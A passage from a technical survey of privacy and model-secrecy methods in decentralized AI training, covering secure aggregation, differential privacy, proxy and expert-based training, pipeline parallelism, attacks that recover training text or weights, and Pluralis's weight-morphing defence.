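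Researchers have since proposed defences for networks without a server. *Lossless Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which neighbours exchange random numbers before training. Each participant adds the difference between the numbers it sent and those it received to its first message. These differences add up to zero across the network, so the noise doesn't distort the overall average. The paper reports 14% higher accuracy on average than with ordinary privacy noise. But the method assumes that everyone follows the rules, and neighbours who pooled their numbers could remove a participant's noise.

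### Secure aggregation

*Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (Byrd and Polychroniadou, 2020) explains a common form of secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have updates of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. Anna and Ben agree on 5, Anna and Carla on −2, and Ben and Carla on 7. The first person named in each pair adds the number and the other subtracts it:

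- Anna sends 0.06 + 5 − 2 = 3.06.
- Ben sends 0.02 − 5 + 7 = 2.02.
- Carla sends 0.01 + 2 − 7 = −4.99.

None of these messages reveals the update behind it, but they add up to 0.09, the correct sum.

This protects individual updates, but everyone still learns the exact sum, so it doesn't prevent leaks from the model or from its change between rounds. With two participants, either can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. In a larger group, all but one of the participants can combine their updates and subtract them to recover the remaining one.

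Pasquini and colleagues found an easier attack for someone who controls two nodes. One node obtains a sum that includes the victim's update, and the other obtains the same sum without it, for example by pretending that the victim has dropped out. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the victim's update. They note that this works even if protected hardware does the adding. An open network in which one person can run several nodes is particularly vulnerable.

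The cryptography itself need not add much overhead. In the version that Byrd and Polychroniadou describe, participants set up their shared secrets once and then send one masked update per round. For very large models, the loss of compression may be a bigger problem. Each node in Covenant-72B chose its own largest numbers to send, but masks cancel only if both members of a pair apply them in the same positions. If every node had to mask every weight, each update would be 72 gigabytes instead of about 2, even at one byte per weight. The nodes could agree on which positions to send, but those would no longer be each node's own largest numbers.

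### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much the result of a computation can depend on one person's or one participant's data. Suppose *d* and *d′* are two collections of data that differ only in whether one participant's data is included. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *O*,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in O] + \delta$$

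A small ε means the results look almost the same whether or not the participant took part. The term δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. The guarantee holds against any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, applied this to whole participants rather than single records. In each round, a trusted server does the following:

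1. It picks *m* participants at random and collects their updates.
2. It *clips* the updates, shrinking any that are longer than a limit *S* to that length. With a limit of 2, it multiplies an update of length 5 by 0.4. No participant can then move the sum by more than *S*.
3. It adds random noise in proportion to *S* and divides by *m*.

In symbols, the noisy average is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{\Delta_r}{\max(1, \lVert\Delta_r\rVert / S)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\right)$$

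where σ sets the amount of noise. Each round uses up some of the privacy guarantee, so the server keeps count and stops training when it reaches the limit.

Geyer and colleagues tested this on recognising handwritten digits, with ε = 8. Without privacy protection the model reached 97% accuracy.

| Participants | Accuracy with differential privacy | Rounds before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 11 |
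| 1,000 | 92% | 54 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 412 |

Small groups do badly because the noise is spread over fewer updates. With the same σ and *S*, the noise in an average of 20 updates is 50 times as large as in an average of 1,000. Covenant-72B averaged about 17 contributors per round over thousands of rounds, so this method would probably have ruined the model. Geyer and colleagues suggest that several hundred hospitals could still benefit, since even the 78% model was much better than any participant could have trained alone.

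An ε of 8 is also a weak formal guarantee. It allows a result to be almost 3,000 times as likely with a participant's data as without it (*e*⁸ ≈ 2,981). Known attacks may achieve far less, but the guarantee doesn't rule out stronger ones.

This method protects participants from one another but not from the server, which sees their updates before adding noise. Without a trusted server, each participant must add enough noise to protect its own update, which reduces accuracy more. Secure aggregation can limit this loss. If everyone sees only the sum of the updates, each participant can add a smaller share of the noise, as Pasquini and colleagues explain.

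Biswas and colleagues tested Muffliato, a method for adding noise in networks without a server. Low noise barely reduced membership inference, medium noise caused training to break down after about 45 rounds, and high noise prevented the model from ever learning properly.

### Shatter's virtual nodes

Biswas and colleagues designed Shatter as an alternative that needs no noise. Each participant runs several *virtual nodes*, which are processes on remote machines that communicate on its behalf. After local training, the participant divides its weights at random into as many pieces as it has virtual nodes and gives one piece to each. The virtual nodes send their pieces to virtual nodes of other participants, chosen at random each round. The receiving nodes forward the pieces to the participants that run them, which average the pieces into their models.

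A participant therefore rarely receives another's whole model and can't tell whose pieces it has. Unlike top-*k* compression, Shatter still sends every weight, so training loses no information. With 16 virtual nodes per participant, the three attacks that Biswas and colleagues tried, including membership inference and gradient inversion, no longer worked. Accuracy was also slightly better than in ordinary peer-to-peer training. Shatter requires additional communication, which the researchers call manageable, and machines to run the virtual nodes.

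Shatter assumes that participants follow the protocol, don't collude, and have verified identities, so that nobody can pose as several participants. Those assumptions may suit a group of hospitals, but not an open network like the one that trained Covenant-72B.

| Protection | Leaks from the shared model | Leaks from individual updates | Leaks from changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Not prevented | Prevented, barring collusion or false nodes | Not prevented |
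| Differential privacy with a trusted server | Limited | Not prevented against the server | Limited |
| Differential privacy with noise from each participant | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Shatter | Not prevented | Reduced, barring collusion or false nodes | Reduced |

None of these methods stops a participant from keeping the final model, since every participant has a complete copy. Differential privacy does make that copy safer for the people whose data was used to train it.

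### Privacy makes cheating harder to detect

Because anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, its validator had to test individual updates to catch useless or harmful ones. Under secure aggregation, it would receive only masked updates that look random. It could test their sum, but a bad sum wouldn't show which participant was responsible. Testing the sums of small groups would narrow down the source, but the smaller the group, the more its sum reveals about each member.

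Differential privacy also interferes with validation. The validator caught people who copied others' work by comparing results on assigned and other text. This works only if updates carry traces of their training data, which privacy noise is supposed to hide. Averaging methods that limit the influence of extreme updates can also weaken privacy. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the versions for peer-to-peer networks give more weight to each node's own model, which makes that model more revealing to its neighbours.

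The test also requires the validator to have the assigned text. This was not a problem for Covenant-72B, which used public text. Hospitals would have to either give the validator some of their patients' records or let it test updates only on other data, which would show whether an update was useful but not whether the hospital had trained on its own patients' records. Hospitals that know one another might accept that and use secure aggregation. An open network that pays strangers can hardly avoid inspecting each update, so anyone who contributes private data to it has to rely on noise or trust the validator.

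## Can a node help to train a model without being given it?

A participant needs a working model to compute gradients, but it doesn't have to be the model that the owner wants to protect. The owner can send out a weaker substitute and later transfer the results of the training to the real model. Alternatively, each participant can train a model, or part of one, and keep it private until the end of training.

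### Training with a compressed stand-in

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, consider a company with a secret model and a customer with secret data, such as a hospital. They want to *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further for a particular task, without either side handing over what it owns. The method works like this:

1. The company picks a few layers of the model as the *adapter*, the only part that training will change. In the language-model tests these were the first two and last two layers. (Here the adapter is a piece of the model itself, not an add-on.)
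2. It compresses all the layers in between into an *emulator*, mainly by leaving out layers at regular intervals. If it can afford to, it then trains the emulator to imitate the original layers, which is called *distillation*.
3. It sends the adapter and the emulator to the hospital.
4. The hospital trains the adapter on its own records and leaves the emulator unchanged. The emulator only has to produce gradients for the adapter that roughly match those from the real layers.
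5. The hospital returns the adapter, and the company puts it back into the full model.

Xiao and colleagues call the result the *plug-in* model. It should beat both the untuned model, since otherwise the training was pointless, and the tuned emulator, since otherwise the hospital could keep the emulator instead. The gap between the plug-in model and the tuned emulator therefore measures both how useful the company's secret layers are to the hospital and how well the method protects them.

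These are average scores on eight question-answering tests, in per cent:

| Model | Full model, untuned | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Full model, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.6 billion parameters) | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | Not tested |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | Not tested |

The plug-in model came close to direct tuning wherever Xiao and colleagues could compare them, but the protection varied far more. On the two larger models, the emulator was 10 to 17 points worse than the plug-in. On the two smaller ones, it was less than 3 points worse and beat the company's untuned original, so the hospital would already have had a better model for its task than the company did at the start. On image classifiers, the gap was under one percentage point in all twelve comparisons.

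### Better substitutes are more worth stealing

The main difference between the smaller and larger language models was distillation, which Xiao and colleagues had the resources to do only for the smaller ones. For GPT2-XL, distillation lowered the plug-in's *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 19.7 to 14.9 and the emulator's from 30.5 to 17.6, shrinking the gap between them from 10.8 to 2.7. A more accurate emulator gives the adapter better gradients, but it also leaves whoever holds it with a better model.

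The test scores may overstate the protection. Without distillation, the emulator consists of unaltered layers of the real model. For OPT-6.7B, the customer received 18 of these layers and the four adapter layers, which make up 22 of the model's 32. A thief could try to fill the gaps with new layers and train only those. The excludability ratio depends on what that would cost, which the emulator's score doesn't measure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that someone might reconstruct the full model and leave the question to future research.

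Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, express the trade-off as a single objective. The owner looks for the compression method *F* that minimises

$$\big[L(\text{plug-in}) - L(\text{full})\big] - \lambda\,\big[L(\text{emulator}) - L(\text{plug-in})\big]$$

where *L* is the loss on test data, "full" is the full model tuned directly, and λ sets how much weight secrecy gets. The first bracket is the quality lost by not tuning the real model, and the second is the emulator's disadvantage. (The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake, since its later equations reward a higher emulator loss.)

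Their method, GradOT, is designed to make the emulator bad at the task while keeping its gradients useful. It estimates how each cut would affect the loss and the adapter's gradients, then prioritizes cuts that raise the loss but barely change the gradients. On OPT-1.3B this gave a plug-in score of 49.8 and a gap of 4.8 points, twice that of the original method. *ScaleOT* (2024), which replaces the less important layers with lightweight modules, reached 49.9 with a gap of 3.7.

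So clever compression can improve both sides of the trade-off, but results on larger models are less encouraging. In Yao and colleagues' tests on OPT-6.7B, the plug-in scored 55.4 and the tuned emulator 50.2. The owner's model scored 2.4 points higher than in Xiao and colleagues' results, while the customer's substitute scored almost 15 points higher. *PrivTune* (2025) also warns that an emulator's structural similarity to the original puts the owner's model at risk.

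*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several participants and gives them more to train. The owner selects the half of the layers that most affect the data passing through them and sends these out as a *proxy*. Participants train the whole proxy on their own data, and a server merges their updates each round. At the end, the owner copies the trained layers over the originals in the full model.

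On LLaMA2-7B, the owner's final model averaged 69.9% on eight tasks, compared with 53.0% for a multi-participant version of Offsite-Tuning and 77.2% for direct tuning on pooled data. Fan and colleagues argue that the proxy is a poor model by itself, citing its score of 37.3% before training, against 50.5% for the untuned full model. But participants end up with the trained proxy, which scored 64.3%. On four language-understanding tasks, the trained proxy outscored the owner's final model by 86.0% to 80.4%, so a participant interested in those tasks would do better to keep the proxy. Fan and colleagues say they aim to reduce the model's exposure and offer no formal guarantee.

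### Exchanging a proxy and keeping the real model

In Offsite-Tuning, one company owns the valuable model. In *Decentralized Federated Learning through Proxy Model Sharing*, Kalra, Wen and colleagues (2021) start with a group of hospitals that each want their own model. In ProxyFL, their method, every participant has a *private model*, which never leaves its machines, and a proxy, which it exchanges with the others. The private models can have different architectures, but the proxies must all have the same architecture.

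Each participant trains its two models side by side, so that each learns from the data and from the other model:

$$L_{\text{private}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,h)$$

$$L_{\text{proxy}} = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CE}(h) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,f)$$

Here *f* is the private model and *h* is the proxy. CE (cross-entropy) penalises wrong answers. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one model's predictions are from the other's and is zero when they agree. If the private model puts the chance of a tumour at 60% and the proxy puts it at 80%, the KL term in the private model's loss is about 0.10. The settings α and β, both 0.3 in the hospital experiment, determine how much the models imitate each other.

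After each round of training, every participant sends its proxy to one other participant, following a schedule that spreads information quickly. With eight participants, information from one can reach all the others in three rounds. Only the proxy's training includes the noise needed for differential privacy, so the noise doesn't directly reduce the private model's accuracy.

Kalra and colleagues tested this on tissue images from four medical centres, training models to recognise whether breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. ProxyFL's private models were right 80.8% of the time on average, compared with 78.6% for ordinary federated learning, 73.4% for training alone and 90.5% for training on pooled data. The advantage over training alone may be smaller than it looks, because the models trained alone also had privacy noise added, which a hospital that shares nothing doesn't need.

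ProxyFL keeps each participant's own model secret, but everyone can copy the proxies. In the tissue experiment, the proxies had the same architecture as the private models, so they were no smaller. The method also doesn't produce one large model that the group owns together. Each participant has to train its private model on its own hardware, so if a group wanted private models the size of Covenant-72B, every member would need enough computing power to train one. Kalra and colleagues assume that all participants act in good faith.

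### Training separate experts and joining them later

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid the need for a substitute by giving everyone a model that is already public. FlexOlmo, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small *router* chooses which experts process each token.

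Each data owner starts with the public model and copies the block in each layer that will become its expert. It trains only this copy and a short list of numbers that the router will use to recognise suitable text. Everything else, including the original blocks, stays frozen. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts work fairly well together, even though their owners exchanged nothing during training.

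| Stage | Coordinator has | Each data owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experts are trained | Public model | Public model and its own data |
| While the experts are trained | Public model | Public model, its own data and its own expert |
| After the experts are joined | Complete model | The same as before, plus the complete model if the coordinator distributes it |

Shi and colleagues trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then seven experts on 50 billion tokens each. The experts' datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, stood in for private collections. Joining the experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. The best earlier method for combining separately trained models reached 47.6.

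In a separate comparison, a smaller version with three experts scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, which covered only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the computing. Training separately lowered quality somewhat, but not by much for the computing used.

During training, no data owner can copy another's expert, but the coordinator eventually gets them all, and each expert may reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether the models continued the text almost word for word. A model trained on the mathematical data alone did so for 1.6% of the documents, the joined model for 0.7%, and a model that had never seen the data for 0.1%. The researchers recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

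The router's numbers can also reveal something about the owner's documents, because they start out as an average over them. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, mix public documents into this average and argue that nobody can recover the private part without knowing how many private documents there were. This protection is weak because an outsider might guess the number. With 10,000 private documents and the 500 public ones used in their tests, the private documents would still make up 95% of the average. Their method also tells the coordinator which public documents most resemble the private data. They say this list carries no private information, but a hospital's list full of articles about HIV would reveal something about its patients.

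FlexOlmo also lets a data owner withdraw, because the coordinator can remove one expert without retraining the rest. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) says that contributors can deactivate their data at any time. This works only if the coordinator keeps control of the joined model, since anyone who has a complete copy can keep using the expert.

A later design, *FlexMoRE* (2026), replaces full-size experts with compact corrections to the public model. Ai2 reports that its best version beat a FlexOlmo-style model that had more than three times as many parameters. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained experts separately for the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Freezing all the shared layers worked badly, so they let each expert's training change some of them and averaged the results. Their model scored 49.1 overall,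 compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on all the data together. But they trained the router on examples from every expert's data, which owners of private data may be unable to provide.

### Someone still has to train and hold the full model

These methods are mostly suited to improving a model that already exists. Offsite-Tuning changed four layers of a finished model, and FlexOlmo's public model was trained on 20 times as many tokens as any one expert. A run like Covenant-72B starts from random weights, so at first there is no trained model to compress. Later there is one, but every layer still needs to change, and the owner would have to keep making new substitutes and transferring the results back. Fan and colleagues say the effects of such repeated transfers need further study.

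Substitutes also don't remove the need for a trusted owner. In Offsite-Tuning, the company has the full model and the hospital depends on it for access. That suits a company selling a service, but participants who built a model together might not want one of them, or an outside coordinator, to have the only complete copy. If the coordinator instead gives the model to everyone, each participant can keep it. Jiang and colleagues plan to send the joined model back to all the participants in this way, so that each can use the others' expertise.

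## Does dividing the model among nodes keep it secret?

Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into blocks of consecutive layers, called stages, and gives each node one. To train its stage, a node needs only its own weights, the outputs of the stage before and the gradients from the stage after. No node has a usable model, so this protects the weights far better than data parallelism can. But a participant may hold different stages at different times, and the numbers that pass between stages reveal a lot about the training text.

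### One batch through four stages

Each stage passes forward numbers called *activations*, which in a language model are one vector per token. A toy model with four stages shows how a stage can train without the other stages' weights. Each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 1, the right answer is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The model outputs 6, which is 1 too high, so the gradient at the output is 1.

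In the backward pass, each stage multiplies the gradient it receives by its input to get the gradient for its own weight. It also multiplies the received gradient by its weight and passes the result to the previous stage.

| Stage | Its weight | Input | Output | Gradient received | Gradient for its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
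| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Stage 2 can correct its weight using only the 2 that came in and the 6 that came back. In a real model with 32 layers, each of the four nodes would hold eight, and they would see the following:

- Node 1 sees the training text, because it turns the tokens into vectors, and the gradients from node 2.
- Nodes 2 and 3 see activations from one neighbour and gradients from the other.
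- Node 4 sees activations from node 3 and also the text, because it has to compare the predictions with the words that actually came next.

Large runs usually have several replicas of each stage and use data parallelism among them, but these nodes share only part of the model.

### Making it work over home connections

Activations have to cross the network for every piece of text, so pipelines normally run inside data centres. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) adapted them to unreliable machines by forming temporary pipelines at random and rearranging them when a node fails. They trained a model with a billion weights shared across layers (about 13 billion without sharing) on cheap cloud GPUs with connections below 200 megabits per second. They also found that slow connections delay training less for larger models. Epoch AI explains that doubling a model's width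 doubles the activations but quadruples the computing, so nodes spend relatively less time waiting for data.

SWARM compressed activations only two- to fourfold. For an 8.6-billion-parameter model, *Agora* puts the activations for one text of 4,096 tokens at 671 megabits, which take over three seconds to cross a single stage boundary at 200 megabits per second. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, made them up to 100 times smaller with a method that their company, Pluralis, also calls Protocol Models. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the method forces all these outputs into the same small set of directions. If every output were a multiple of (1, 2, 2), for example, a node could send the single number 3 in place of (3, 6, 6). The message is

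$$C = (X - P - T)\,U_k$$

where *X* is the activations and *U*ₖ contains the *k* permitted directions. *P* encodes the positions of the tokens and *T* is a fixed part of their vectors. The receiver already has *P* and *T*, so it can add them back and recover *X* exactly. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model, *k* was about 51, compared with a width of 5,120.

Ramasinghe and colleagues reported no drop in quality, even with connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *ResBM*. They work for Macrocosmos, a competitor, but they tested Pluralis's own released code and trained for longer. On models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters and at least eight stages, the Pluralis method ended with a loss 0.40 to 0.45 higher than without compression (about 50% to 57% higher perplexity), and the gap was still growing. Their own method, which compresses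 only at the stage boundaries, had a stable gap of 0.24 to 0.30. Each result comes from a single run, but both methods apparently make the model worse.

Pluralis has used its method in two public runs. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, more than 1,700 consumer GPUs trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in the first, Node0 (2025). Its successor, Pluralis-8B, ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Pluralis's own machines and 330 nodes supplied by contributors trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre of H100 chips with the same computing power would have. The run used about a sixteenth as much computing as Covenant-72B.

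Macrocosmos announced its own pipeline system in 2025. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which a central *orchestrator* assigns layers to paid contributors, called miners, and *validators* check the miners' work by repeating some of it. It reports early tests that compressed activations up to 128-fold. Macrocosmos has kept working on this approach, though its largest attempt, Orion-100B, was short-lived.

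A mixture-of-experts model can also be divided by expert. Epoch AI describes SPES, a 2025 protocol, as placing different experts on different nodes. This probably hides less of the model than dividing it by layer, because every token also passes through attention layers and a router, and any node that runs those parts has their weights.

### Collecting the stages one at a time

A participant who leaves and rejoins under a new name may be given a different stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* calculates how soon this would yield the whole model. Suppose the model has *S* stages with *R* replicas each, and the attacker controls a share *p* of all the nodes. At every time step, the organiser picks a node at random for each of the *RS* places. The attacker fails to get a particular place with probability 1 − *p*, and fails to get any place in a particular stage over *T* steps with probability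 (1 − *p*)^(RT). The chance of having held every stage at least once is therefore

$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S$$

With *p* = 0.001, *R* = 10 and *S* = 32, the attacker might have one node in a pool of 1,000:

| Time steps | Chance of having held all 32 stages |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 10⁶⁴ |
| 100 | About 1 in 2 million |
| 200 | 1% |
| 300 | 20% |
| 500 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 99.86% |

(One node can't hold 32 stages at once, so the true chance after one step is zero. The formula treats every place as a separate draw.)

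A system that looks safe at any given moment can therefore leak the whole model over time. Training runs are long enough for this to happen. Pluralis-8B, for example, took about 60,000 steps. Unless the organiser has some further protection, the attack takes little more work than taking part, so the excludability ratio is close to zero.

The calculation assumes a fresh random assignment at every step, but in real systems a node normally keeps its stage until it leaves. An attacker's progress therefore depends on how often it can rejoin. Collecting all 32 stages takes about 130 random assignments on average. At one assignment per node per day, a single node would need more than four months and ten nodes would need about two weeks. *Unextractable Protocol Models* suggests making newcomers wait and preferring those who have waited longest. It also notes that if few others are waiting, an attacker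 who rejoins will probably get the same place back.

Pluralis-8B had only seven stages, and contributors could join only the middle five. If assignments had been random, an attacker would have needed about 11 of them to collect all five stages. Ten nodes joining at once would have covered all five about half the time, without rejoining. But the Authorizer program sent newcomers to whichever stage was short of nodes, so the odds would have depended on which other nodes were joining and leaving. Rejoining would hardly have attracted attention, since *Agora* reports 669 joins and 607 departures.

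The attacker would still lack the first and last stages, which ran only on Pluralis's machines. *Unextractable Protocol Models* considers an attacker in this position, who could freeze the stolen stages and train replacements for the missing ones. The paper doesn't measure how much computing that would take, so it leaves open whether holding back two stages prevents theft of the model or only delays it.

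An organiser could also restrict each participant to one stage permanently, but the free accounts that Pluralis accepts as identification would make this hard to enforce.

Stages copied at different times won't match perfectly, because training changes all of them between copies. Early in a run, this mismatch may ruin the assembled model, but later the weights usually change slowly, and some further training may be enough to repair it. If the nodes keep running the finished model for customers, its weights no longer change, so an attacker can take as long as necessary to copy the stages. Pluralis proposes scrambling the stages regularly so that pieces from different times never fit together.

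### Copies that the system itself hands out

To replace nodes that leave, a pipeline system has to give newcomers the current weights of a stage. In Node0, newcomers downloaded these from another node. Snewin gives the size as 2.4 gigabytes per layer, including optimiser state, which takes four minutes to download at 80 megabits per second. In Pluralis-8B, contributors downloaded a recent checkpoint of their stage from cloud storage while they were still queueing to join. An attacker could therefore copy a stage and leave without doing any work. *Agora* doesn't describe any limit that kept newcomers to the checkpoint of their own stage. If there was none, an attacker could copy every stage without joining more than once.

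Quinque and colleagues describe even broader sharing in IOTA. At each *full synchronisation*, miners share their complete, uncompressed weights and optimiser states with the others assigned to the same layer. This lets new miners join and validators reproduce a miner's work. Because validators check miners chosen at random, a validator will eventually copy the state of every layer. The orchestrator can see all interactions between participants, and the system records all the data they create or handle in a "globally accessible database". If ordinary miners can read the weights in that database, they can collect the entire model without changing layers.

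IOTA's designers wanted this visibility so they could calculate payments and catch cheats. Checking conflicts with secrecy here, just as it does with Covenant-72B's validator.

In Pluralis's system, the messages between stages pass through *trainers*, programs that fetch the training text and send it through the pipeline. A trainer holds no weights, but it sends each stage its input, receives the output, and keeps the activations from each boundary until the gradients come back. In the toy model, someone who saw a 2 enter stage 2 and a 1 leave it would know that the stage's weight was 0.5. A real stage has too many weights for this calculation, but whoever runs a trainer could use the recorded inputs and outputs to train an imitation of each stage separately. Nobody appears to have measured what this would require. Until someone does, letting outsiders run trainers is risky. The Authorizer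 is designed to admit trainers as well as nodes that hold weights.

Pluralis had the whole model, although *Agora* claims that no party ever does. Pluralis ran all the nodes in the first and last stages and four in each of the others, and its nodes saved the checkpoints. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The claim can therefore hold only for individual machines and outside contributors. Those contributors had to trust Pluralis with a model they had helped train but couldn't run themselves, much as the hospital in Offsite-Tuning depends on the company.

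### Reading the training text from activations

Dividing the model makes data privacy harder to protect. In Covenant-72B, each update blended the effects of about 11.8 million tokens, whereas a pipeline sends a separate vector for every token. Secure aggregation can't help, because the next stage needs each vector and couldn't use a sum of activations from different texts.

Activations contain everything needed to identify the text that produced them, although companies sometimes assume they are unreadable. In *split learning* and *split inference*, for example, a client runs the first layers on its own device and sends only the activations to a server, so that the text never leaves the device. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in language models of the usual kind, different texts practically always produce different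 activations. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations.

An attacker who has the weights of the earlier layers can recover the text one token at a time. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. The attacker tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, keeps it, and moves on to the second position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 50,000 attempts per token, and using gradients to guide the search can find the right one much sooner.

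Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested two versions of this attack on GPT-2, using the activations from its last layer. Their own version recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts without error, at about 28 seconds per token. In a separate comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovered all 100 texts at 0.65 seconds per token. Both methods require the model's weights, which a node in the middle of a pipeline isn't supposed to have.

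Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, found a way around this for fine-tuning. They split a model into six stages and made the third an honest-but-curious attacker, which knew its own layers and the activations it received. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker downloads the public model that the victim is fine-tuning and runs Wikipedia text through its early layers. This produces pairs of texts and activations.
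2. It trains a second model on these pairs to turn activations back into text.
3. It applies this second model to the activations that arrive during the real training.

This works because fine-tuning barely changes the early layers, so the public model's activations closely resemble the real ones. Dai and colleagues tested it on invented personal records and counted how many details the attacker recovered exactly:

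| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 100% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 62% | 42% | 99% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 42% | 16% | 95% |

By comparison, prompting the finished model for the same details never yielded more than 18% of the email addresses or 1% of the phone numbers, so a participant in the pipeline can learn much more than a later user of the model. The attacker also follows all the rules during training, so nobody can detect the attack from its behaviour.

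The attack became less accurate when the attacker held a later stage, and it failed almost completely when the second model had a different architecture from the victim's. More importantly, it needs a public starting model. A run that starts from random weights has none, so an attacker would have to get the earlier stages another way, such as by joining repeatedly. Keeping the weights secret also helps protect the data, because an attacker who collects the early stages can use them to read the text that passes through later ones.

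These experiments used uncompressed activations. Compression probably makes the attacks harder, but the compressed activations still have far more bits than are needed to encode the text. Even at 100-fold compression, a model with a width of 4,096 sends about 41 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is 656 bits, while identifying one token out of 50,000 takes only 16.

Pluralis's method seems to reveal the text without any attack. To restore the activations, the receiving node has to add back *T*, the fixed part of each token's vector, which requires knowing which tokens are in the text. This did no harm in Pluralis-8B, which trained on public web pages, but it would rule out the method for patient records.

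With a different form of compression, a hospital could run the first and last stages itself, so outsiders would see only activations and gradients. This works best when one hospital owns all the data. If several hospitals train a model together, each needs a copy of the first stage to process its own records. Any of them that also runs a node in the second stage has the weights it needs to read the others' records.

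## Can the pieces be made useless to someone who collects them?

A pipeline never gives one node the whole model, but a participant who keeps rejoining under new names can collect the stages one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, which researchers at Pluralis presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes a way to make such a collection useless. At regular intervals, the nodes change the weights on both sides of every stage boundary. The current stages still fit together and the model gives the same answers, but a stage copied before a change doesn't fit one copied after it.

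Joining mismatched stages produces nonsense, and repairing them with further training takes a lot of compute. But the changes that cause the mismatch follow simple algebra, so an attacker who makes the right observations can work them out and reverse them.

### Changing the coordinates at a boundary

The order of the numbers in the activations passed between stages is arbitrary. If two neighbouring stages both swapped the first number with the second, the model would work exactly as before. The method uses a much larger family of such changes.

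Suppose a stage finishes by multiplying its internal values *H* by a weight matrix *V*, and the next stage starts by multiplying what it receives by *U*. For any matrix *T* that has an inverse,

$$H V U = H V (T T^{-1}) U = H (V T)(T^{-1} U)$$

So the earlier stage can replace *V* with *VT*, and the later stage can replace *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, without changing the result. The researchers call this a *morphing step*. A node in the earlier stage generates a random *T* and its inverse and sends them to the next stage. Both stages multiply them into their weights and then delete them. Each later step adds another transform on top, so after *t* steps

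$$V(t) = V\,T(1)\,T(2)\cdots T(t), \qquad U(t) = T(t)^{-1}\cdots T(2)^{-1}\,T(1)^{-1}\,U$$

A small example has two numbers per vector and these starting weights:

$$V(0)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad U(0)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the internal values are (1, 2), the earlier stage sends (3, 2) and the later stage turns this into (6, 5). Now the nodes carry out two morphing steps, a quarter turn and then a change of sign in the second number:

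$$T(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T(2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights become

$$V(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad V(2)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad U(2)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

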